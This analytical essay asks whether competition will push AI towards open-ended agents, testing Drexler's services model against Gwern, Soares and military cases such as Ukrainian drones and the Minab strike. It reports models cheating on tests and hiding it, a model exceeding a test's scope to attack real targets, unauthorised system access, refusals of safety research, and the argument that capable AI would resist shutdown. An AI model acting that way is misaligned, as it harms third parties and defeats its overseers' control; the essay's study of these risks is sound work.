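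Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly society is transformed. A system that finds promising drugs faster, for example, doesn't shorten the clinical trials that follow. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

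Amdahl's law applies to this argument too. If the trials take most of the time, a company gains very little by removing people from drug discovery, so it turns its attention to the trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether testing can be made faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. The bottlenecks they describe slow the removal of humans, but they don't give anyone a reason to stop trying.

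In section 24 of his report, Drexler answers the speed argument by separating three roles. *Participation* means doing part of the work, which can delay it. *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results. *Monitoring* means watching for trouble and stepping in if needed. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the cycle of work, so they need not slow it down. The experienced users of Claude Code seem to have given up participating in each step and monitored more actively instead.

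But the section covers only basic AI research, not applications. A trade or a surgical procedure takes effect at once, so a monitor who is not allowed to delay it may notice a problem too late.

AI research provides partial evidence that work can speed up greatly while humans stay in charge. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control and mainly used AI as an assistant.

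It may have limited the gain. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the rate of progress increased. Amdahl's law would predict such a gap if AI sped up only some of the work. But the two figures cover different periods, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

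How long human review lasts may depend as much on habit as on cost. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI argued that competition would not plausibly force companies to give up human review altogether. One reader objected that people often defer to experts, and that workers who keep hearing about superhuman AI will defer to it too. The 93 per cent acceptance rate suggests this is a real danger. A company can keep human reviewers, and accept the delay, even after they have stopped affecting its decisions.

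### Longer tasks and endless goals

All of this pressure is for autonomy within a task. In Gwern's examples, people want to find a particular photo or reach their destination without driving, and each of these tasks has an end point. Gwern's argument shows that more autonomous systems will outcompete Karnofsky's tools in many markets, but Drexler's services can do all the tasks Gwern lists.

Agents also save their users effort. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, compares delegating to an AI with taking a car to a mechanic. A lawyer whose car makes an odd noise just asks the mechanic to fix it, because investigating the noise and specifying every step of the repair would take more effort. This is a good reason to buy a system that can work out the steps of a task for itself, but not to buy one that keeps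 working after the task is done.

Gwern's superset proof also does not extend to open-ended goals. An agent can do what a tool does because acting is an extra ability that it can leave unused, but an open-ended goal is not an extra ability. A system with the goal of improving the car forever would have no reason to stop after fixing it, even if it could.

Some jobs do continue indefinitely. A retailer wants its website online every day, but it only needs the site to meet a standard, such as being available 99.9 per cent of the time. Once the system running the site meets that standard at a reasonable cost, more computers and money would add almost nothing. If the goal were to maximise profit, more resources would always help. The retailer can also hire the system for a year at a time and then decide whether to renew.

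The best economic case for giving an AI an open-ended goal is that its owner wouldn't have to think of tasks. An AI that was always looking for ways to make money might find opportunities that nobody had thought to ask about. A bounded service can do much of this, since an owner can ask for the ten best opportunities this month and choose among them. An AI whose goal was to increase the company's value indefinitely would also have a reason to keep every dollar invested, so its owner would have to worry about whether it would allow withdrawals when the owner eventually wanted to spend the money.

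## Do systems built for bounded tasks stay bounded?

An AI system could end up with an open-ended goal that nobody intended. Developers train large models by rewarding good results, and they understand little of what training produces inside them. A company might therefore order a service with a clear end point and get a system with goals that extend beyond it. Drexler's claim about demand would still hold, since no customer asked for the extra goals, but it would be much less reassuring.

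### Planning as a by-product

One route is planning that might arise inside a model without anyone intending it, which Carlsmith calls "byproducts of sophistication". He thinks this is more likely the more useful planning is. He quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with natural selection, which selected for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced animals that plan, even though it does no planning itself.

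A system may also work out more than its developers meant it to know. Carlsmith points out that it could infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a model ignorant of its own situation.

These are reasons to expect capable planners, whether single models or combinations of modules. They don't show that the planners would have open-ended goals, because a model can plan how to complete a translation and stop when it is done.

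### Long tasks and persistent aims

Nate Soares, who doubted that services could capture "the heart of intelligence", also says that a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. A good chess program already wants checkmate in this sense. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people would reasonably start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

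Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that changed targets at each one would rarely finish anything, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. Soares therefore thinks that ability on long tasks and want-like behaviour are more or less the same thing, and that both come in degrees.

He adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people want things like good food, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. Soares expects a trained AI to have a similar mix of aims that happened to correlate with success in training. An AI that was very good at removing obstacles would then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He says he offers even less argument for this claim than for the one about persistence.

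Drexler can accept the claim about persistence, because a coding agent that gets past every obstacle and stops when the program works is an excellent service. The claim about unintended targets challenges his position, because a system could keep pursuing such a target after the task is done.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes unintended AI behaviour to AIs being "grown, not crafted". Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. Neither the users nor Anthropic's engineers wanted this, but training rewards any cheating that the graders miss. The example shows that developers can get behaviour they didn't intend, but it is weaker support for the supplement's claim that AIs get more "driven" as they get more effective,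 since faulty grading would be enough to explain the cheating.

### Could a tool recommend becoming an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Drexler, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even a pure tool might lead to an agent. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most effective one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be stated openly in the plan, which could have the same effect by getting the person to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

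One reader objected that a tool told to finish a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. Ending a calculation does not limit what happens to the software afterwards.

Armstrong is right about stopping, but in his argument the agent inherits the goal the person gave the tool. If somebody asks how to make a million paperclips, the tool might recommend an agent that makes a million paperclips, and Drexler would call that a service. The agent's goal would be open-ended only if the request had no limit.

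However, a system with a bounded goal can still use unbounded means. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The game would end, but only after the damage was done. Whether a system's effects stay bounded therefore depends largely on whether it has to treat its use of resources as a drawback.

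### Training as a constraint

Drexler thinks training normally does impose such penalties. In section 8 of his report, he argues that optimising a system for a task removes whatever the task doesn't need, because it would use up time, memory or computing power. He compares this to a competitive race car, which can't carry a load of passengers. He concludes that stronger optimisation tends to reduce risk if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and if the optimisation penalises both resource use and side effects. He calls these conditions natural for AI services. For example, a system with one sentence to translate would waste effort by gathering resources for the future.

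One of his examples is outdated. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a general-purpose model can do both. His point about behaviour has held up better than his point about abilities, since a model that can plan a route need not do so while it translates.

Section 7 of Drexler's report covers open-ended training. Researchers had already given agents a form of curiosity, which led them to explore unfamiliar situations and learn skills that might be useful later. Drexler argues that this need not produce anything like a person's life goals, even if the agent learns an unlimited range of bounded tasks. He thinks people expect otherwise because they are thinking of animals, which evolved in competition and learn from their own lives.

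In section 18 he separates the training process from the agent it produces. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the agent. The finished agent need not receive any reward or try to get one. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, for example, researchers could not add up the scores as if they all measured one kind of value. They had to keep adjusting the scores to make them useful for training.

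Soares would agree that reward is not the goal. He uses birth control to illustrate that people, similarly, don't try to maximise what evolution selected them for. Drexler's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that trained agents will pursue reward forever, but it leaves open what they will pursue instead.

Drexler also warns that reinforcement learning could drive harmful behaviour on a large scale. He imagines a system with full internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. A less dramatic example is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. Although each conversation ends, a longer one would always score better on that objective.

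### When training rewards overstepping

Drexler's argument works much better for useless activity than for useful rule-breaking. As an invented example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point in training. A model that keeps to the rules succeeds 20 per cent of the time on a hard task, and a forbidden shortcut raises this to 60 per cent. The developer subtracts 2 points whenever the graders notice the shortcut. If they notice it with probability *d*, the average scores are:

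- within the rules: 0.2
- with the shortcut: 0.6 − 2*d*

Training will favour the shortcut unless the graders notice it more than 20 per cent of the time. If they notice it 5 per cent of the time, the shortcut earns an average of 0.5 points, and more training will make the model use it more.

Now suppose the model spends part of its time gathering computing power that it can't use on the task. Its success rate stays at 20 per cent at best, and any penalty for using time or computing power lowers its score. Training will discourage such behaviour even if the graders never notice it. We might therefore expect trained models to break rules to complete a task more often than they pursue their own projects.

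Training can correct only behaviour that affects the score. If every training run ends as soon as the model submits its answer, a tendency to carry on afterwards doesn't affect the score, so training would not directly discourage it. It also isn't obvious why training would create that tendency.

The two sides therefore disagree about the empirical question of whether models trained on increasingly long and hard tasks will pursue each task and then stop, or acquire aims that carry over from one task to the next.

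### The test of July 2026

The best-documented case of overstepping comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the bounded task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most severe case it tried to attack a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

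The test conditions were unusual. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said a configuration mistake had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. The testers had also assumed that a model with alignment training would not need to be told explicitly not to manipulate people.

Later experiments make it less convincing that confusion about what was real caused the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate did not fall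 when the researchers stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack, so the 83 per cent is not an estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The difference between models is more informative because they all faced the same situation.

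This is close to what Soares describes. When the model couldn't get through by the intended route, it kept looking for another way. But its target was still the piece of data the testers had asked for.

### Do more capable models overstep more?

Greater effectiveness does not seem to make models overstep by itself. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, every model sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, either by going outside the task's scope or by breaking an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an attempted cheating rate of 14.1 per cent. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training have a large effect.

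Two other results do link overstepping with more advanced models. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. According to The Indian Express, AISI also found that Mythos 5 showed "motivated reasoning", or reasoning biased towards continuing its approach, more often than Anthropic's less capable models. But each comparison covers only one company's models, which may differ in training as well as capability.

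If the details of training matter as much as AISI concluded, developers should be able to make models keep to their limits more reliably, as Drexler expects. But every model in the July analysis cheated sometimes, which counts against his suggestion that the necessary conditions come naturally with services. AISI also warns that training the behaviour away may not be easy, since people had reported it in leading models more than a year earlier. Customers have a reason to demand better, because an agent that fakes a result has cheated them. They have less reason to object when an agent gets them a real result by harming someone else, unless the law makes them pay for the harm.

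Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents cause serious trouble outside such tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but a list of known cases can't give a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would understate how often models cause such incidents when they can, because most of the models probably had no opportunity. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them more closely.

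### What would count as an open-ended goal?

A model that oversteps on a bounded task has ignored a limit on its methods, but this doesn't show that its goal has no end. It may still stop when the task is done, just as a marathon runner who secretly takes a bus still stops at the finish line. The table lists observations that would help distinguish a model that ignores limits on its methods from one whose goal has no end.

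| Situation | Overstepping on a bounded task | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished, with time and money left over | The system stops | It carries on |
| The user sets an unrelated task | It pursues the new task | It uses the new task to serve its old aim |
| More resources are available than the task needs | It takes only what helps with the task | It keeps gathering them for later |
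| Its own aim conflicts with the task | No such conflict arises | It does the task worse to serve its aim |

No single observation would show that a system built for bounded tasks has developed a goal beyond them. A program may keep running because it is faulty, or because a user asked for a service that runs all year. Better evidence would be the same aim reappearing across many unrelated tasks, especially if the system did worse on those tasks in order to pursue it.

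*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. A model with a lasting aim of its own might have a reason to do this, because the research could lead people to change or restrict it. The study found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. A refusal can reflect a preference that carries over from task to task, but a model that refuses work is not gathering resources or pursuing a project of its own.

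AISI published that study in April 2026, so it doesn't cover Mythos 5. Such short tests may also miss an aim that takes a long time to appear. Researchers would learn more by watching an agent that keeps its memory through months of unrelated jobs and has spare time and money between them.

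## Do armed forces need general-purpose agents?

Drexler lists military competition first among the drives that do not in themselves call for AGI agents. It looks like the hardest case for him, because an army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't. In section 27 of his report, he accepts that competition will push armies to let machines make some decisions, but argues that it gives them little reason to hand over the most important ones.

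### Tactics for machines, strategy for people

Drexler starts with *tactical* actions, such as steering a vehicle, guiding a missile or launching an interceptor. Computers react much faster than people, and an army that gives up this advantage may suffer for it. He therefore expects machines to control many such actions directly.

Strategic plans guide what an army does over months or years, so planning well matters more than planning quickly. A slowly made plan can still provide for a fast response. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy includes a swift and overwhelming counterstrike.

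He then points out that a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. A general could ask for several plans, each with its likely drawbacks, benefits and risks. The system would drop a plan only if another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so the general wouldn't need to tell it how to weigh casualties against territory. A general in a hurry could glance down the list and choose by instinct.

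Drexler also expects senior commanders to want to keep their authority. Unless they are very confident that a machine will choose as they would wish, the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand over higher-level decisions. He thinks they will keep these decisions unless someone forces them out, perhaps more powerful people who no longer trust them.

### When strategy has to be fast

The nuclear example also shows a weakness in this argument. The United States had decades to write its plan, but a president who learns of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide whether to carry it out. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide quickly whether to believe it. He correctly reported a false alarm. His judgement mattered far more than a faster response would have, but the speed of the missiles limited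 how long he could think.

Machine-speed tactics could leave even less time. If two armies let machines run their defences, each machine's response may trigger the other's, and a small clash could grow before any leader hears of it. Stock markets had a similar problem in May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse. Exchanges can pause trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can impose a pause on two hostile armies.

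Drexler thinks that events requiring an unplanned, large-scale response at superhuman speed will be rare. He adds that leaders could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. This could give machines the most freedom at the most dangerous moments, when nobody has time to correct them. Even if such events are rare, a single mistake could start a nuclear war.

Even so, a machine with standing permission to answer an attack has a bounded job, though a very dangerous one. Drexler's proposal in section 29 of the report is closer to an open-ended task. He suggests that security services could have vastly more resources than any attacker, including resources to act against potential threats in advance. A government can always imagine another threat, and more surveillance or weapons would always help a little. It could limit the task by setting a budget and a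 standard of protection, but a frightened government might not want to.

### The argument for military agents

Gwern expects armed forces, like markets, to favor AIs that can act on their own. An army, Gwern argues, wants a drone to kill Osama bin Laden on sight, not to report where he was an hour ago. The US Air Force struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that the pressure of operations was leading those overseers to approve actions without scrutiny. By 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

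This is a good argument against Karnofsky's tool AI, but it does little to weaken Drexler's position. He already expects machines to take over such actions, and the task in the example is a bounded one that ends with one man's death.

Carlsmith counts military goals among the tasks that benefit from planning, so his argument from usefulness covers strategy as well as tactics. He adds that even a system that only gives advice may need to plan, because it has to decide what information to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Drexler's menu of excellent options might therefore come from the kind of strategic planner that worries Carlsmith, even if a commander makes the final choice. But the planner's job could end when it delivers the menu, so Carlsmith and Drexler could both be right.

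Chan and colleagues argue that militaries "may perceive" that more agentic systems would give them an advantage over enemies who have to wait for human decisions. If one military adopts such a system, others may feel forced to follow, with less and less attention to safety. The focus on perception is a strong point, because armies must buy most of their weapons before a war shows whether they work, so a mistaken belief in the value of agents could create as much demand as a correct one.

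Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives reasons to think that such a belief would be exaggerated. Good opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if it had failed, the attacking army could have been surrounded. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed. Weisiger also expects many of the benefits of speed to arrive well before AGI does, so an army could get them from narrower systems.

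General intelligence might be more useful for designing weapons than for operating them. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks. Laboratories, test ranges and factories would then become the bottleneck. His argument supports automating research and development, which is the central service in Drexler's model. An army could use that service to design a better missile, and it has no obvious use for a system with aims of its own.

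### Drones that finish the job alone

Ukraine offers the best evidence of what an army buys when it is fighting for survival. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. It reports that self-navigating drones hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled ones.

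Jamming is the main reason Ukraine's army lets drones finish attacks on their own. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and Russian jammers often cut the link during the last part of the flight. A drone that has already locked on to its target can continue without the pilot. Drexler's section on competition gives speed and quality as reasons to let machines decide. Ukraine's army also has the simpler reason that pilots often lose contact with their drones.

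The savings are large. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) puts the price of one company's guidance module at $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 without the module and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. If a $100 module raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit costs $800. Training also takes less time, since CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

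The hit rates come from people who use or sell the drones, and a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. One drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tried was "raw" and worked poorly against moving vehicles.

The Ukrainian defence ministry has since tested this. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, from September 2026, describes a trial in which drones had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. A drone with a 75 per cent hit rate would have about an 84 per cent chance of passing, while one with a 15 per cent hit rate would have only about a 6 per cent chance. The result therefore fits the higher figure, although seven companies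 are a small sample and a test range is easier than a battlefield. The ministry also said that the number of hits with AI guidance had grown tenfold since the start of the year.

These are narrow systems. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies preferred to train small models on small datasets because they had to update the models quickly and run them on cheap chips inside the drone. A large general-purpose model wouldn't fit on such a chip, and jamming would prevent the drone from connecting to one in a data centre.

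Their freedom to act is growing, however. In the designs CSIS described, a person normally chose the target and the drone flew the last stretch. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes a drone called Hornet that can identify and track targets by itself after launch. According to Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence analysis company Janes, Ukraine can send hundreds of them towards a general area more than 100 miles away, where AI guides them to military targets as they find them.

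The defence ministry says that a human decides when to use AI against the enemy. That can be true whether the human chooses a vehicle or an area. The US defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Hornet meets that definition if nobody confirms its target. Military experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still expect armies to need operators, partly because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone against friendly troops or civilians.

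Missile defence has relied on automation for much longer, because crews have so little time to react. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and travels at 1 kilometre per second arrives in 25 seconds. Mistakes at that speed can be deadly. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on the jet. Slower threats give people more time to act. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), an operator locks an interceptor drone on to an incoming attack drone, and the interceptor then pursues it alone.

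Drones and interceptors behave as Drexler expected of tactical systems. Competition is removing people from the final seconds of an engagement, and in some cases from the choice of target. But the task still ends with the strike, so a drone that destroys itself on impact doesn't need longer-term goals.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Much of the work of a military headquarters falls between split-second tactics and long-term strategy. Staff officers decide which buildings to bomb, in what order and with which weapons. In the US war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, they used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to help make these decisions.

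Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents the results to planners. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff using Maven did in minutes much of the work of preparing a proposed target list, which could take hours in earlier wars. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

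One of the places they hit was an elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images had shown changes to the site for almost a decade. An analyst reportedly noticed some of them in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

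The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the role of AI remains in dispute. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the teams that protect civilians and too much reliance on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The head of US Central Command has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

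If they are right, Minab is a case of the arrangement Drexler recommends, in which a machine prepares options and people choose among them. His argument assumes that the options are excellent. In Minab, one option was a school that an old record listed as a military site, and somebody who saw it as one entry in a long list would have had little chance to notice the error. People can only control such decisions if they have the time and information to reject the options they are given.

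The shortage of time was largely a choice. If a proper check takes one person two hours, 50 people could check 1,000 targets in one 40-hour working week. The Pentagon has about three million staff, and the United States chose when to attack. But the government had cut the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Drexler was right that people could have had time to think, but, as Gwern argued, an organisation in a hurry might not give it to them.

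Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions might catch the next such error, but they could also lead staff to rely on the software even more.

### General-purpose models at headquarters

The Pentagon's plans go well beyond drones and target lists. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. It orders seven "pace-setting projects", several of which involve general-purpose models or agents:

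- GenAI.mil offers leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.
- Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Swarm Forge looks for new ways to fight with and against AI-enabled systems, including drone swarms.

The strategy also requires suppliers to be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. This is strong evidence of demand for models that can do many kinds of work. An organisation with three million staff has too many different jobs to commission a specialised model for each.

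Agent Network is the project most relevant to Drexler's claim because it covers work from campaign planning, which he would call strategic, to the execution of attacks. It was due to show initial results by July 2026. The term "decision support" suggests people will still decide, but "execution" could mean anything from passing on an order to choosing when to fire.

The table sorts the main systems by breadth and by what is left for a person to decide.

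| System | Breadth | What it does by itself | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided attack drone | Narrow | Flies the last stretch and strikes | Which target to hit |
| Hornet drone | Narrow | Finds and tracks targets | Which area to attack |
| Maven | Wide within military intelligence | Combines data and proposes targets | Whether and when to attack |
| GenAI.mil | General-purpose | Answers requests | What to do with the answers |
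| Agent Network | Probably general-purpose | Plans campaigns and supports attacks, if it works as intended | Still unclear |

None of these systems needs an open-ended goal. The Department of War has an open-ended goal, to stay ahead of its rivals indefinitely, but it divides the work into projects with named leaders, deadlines and monthly reports. It also tells its buyers to insist on modular designs, so that they can replace one component without depending on the original contractor. This arrangement resembles Drexler's collection of services much more than a single, permanent agent.

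But in the American strategy, Hegseth tells military leaders to accept some doubt about alignment in exchange for speed. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he creates a monthly board that can waive any internal rule the law doesn't require. In section 27, Drexler had expected leaders to hold on to their authority because they would doubt whether machines share human preferences.

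Less is publicly known about Chinese practice. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted one of Meta's open Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and operational decisions. Earlier that year the *South China Morning Post* described an "AI commander" that researchers at a Chinese military university had built for computer war games. They kept it in the laboratory because the Communist Party reserves command of the armed forces for itself. A party that fears rival centres of power has a strong reason to keep strategic authority in human hands. Both news reports are two years old, though, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese units use today.

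### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the January strategy, officials must also add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts. The government's dispute with Anthropic centred on the same issue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

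A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to shape how its models behave was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

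The dispute shows that the American military wants general-purpose models without a supplier's limits on their use, but not that it wants models with unlimited goals. An autonomous weapon can have a single target, and even a vast surveillance programme can consist of bounded searches. The government may also have had no immediate plan for either use and only wanted its own officials to decide.

The argument about influence gives Drexler some support. A military that distrusts a model because an American company could alter its behaviour should be even more wary of a model with lasting aims of its own. But the California ruling is a reason for caution, since a designation meant as a punishment would be poor evidence of what commanders fear. Commanders might also delegate more once they have removed the supplier's influence, because they would then believe the model obeys only them.

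### The statements of November 2026

The American and Chinese governments have both said that people should stay in control. On 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "SI", short for superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI.

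Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved. This rule would allow a drone that picks its own target, which a rule about any military decision might forbid. It is close to Drexler's distinction, since it keeps strategy for people and leaves tactics to machines.

China's account was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. That wording doesn't mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to settle which operations count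 as major and how much human participation would be enough.

In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower but firmer agreement, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a written statement and that the official Chinese summary echoed it. A promise about nuclear weapons is also easier to keep, because it slows neither side on an ordinary battlefield.

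Neither agreement has slowed the growth of tactical autonomy. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Two Senate bills from June that aim to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces have not passed.

The word "involved" is the weakest part of Bessent's account, because it covers both someone who spends a week examining a war plan and someone who approves a list of 1,000 targets without time to check them. If Petraeus is right about Minab, the strike there would have satisfied the agreement.

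## Does a race with rivals create its own need for AGI?

A government might want AGI before a rival gets it, even if AI services could do every job its army and economy need. Wei Dai raised this objection to Drexler's report in 2019, suggesting that if building an AGI quickly could let somebody take over the world, many people would find that a compelling motive by itself.

The objection only requires somebody to believe that the first owner of an AGI could dominate everyone else, even if AGI is no better than services at translation, surgery or missile guidance. A race to become that owner is an extreme form of military competition, so if winning it takes an AGI agent, at least one of the drives on Drexler's list does require one.

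### Preparing defences first

In his report's discussion of domination (sections 29 to 32), Drexler accepts that comprehensive services could build AGI agents unless somebody imposes limits. But he expects these agents to arrive in a world that already has superintelligent advice and security services, which would remove most of their advantage. An AI can be enormously capable by today's standards and still have no power over people whose own systems are just as capable.

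He sketches how a civilisation might prepare. Some AI systems would design attacks and others defences, competing in simulations that favour the attackers. Governments would then deploy the defences that held up, backed by far more resources than any attacker could gather. Surveillance would provide estimates of the most that each untrusted group could physically do, and security services would block anything dangerous.

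All this takes time, and Dai doubted there would be enough, because as soon as services were good enough, someone could connect them into an AGI or ask them to design one. AGI agents would then appear at about the same time as the services meant to guard against them.

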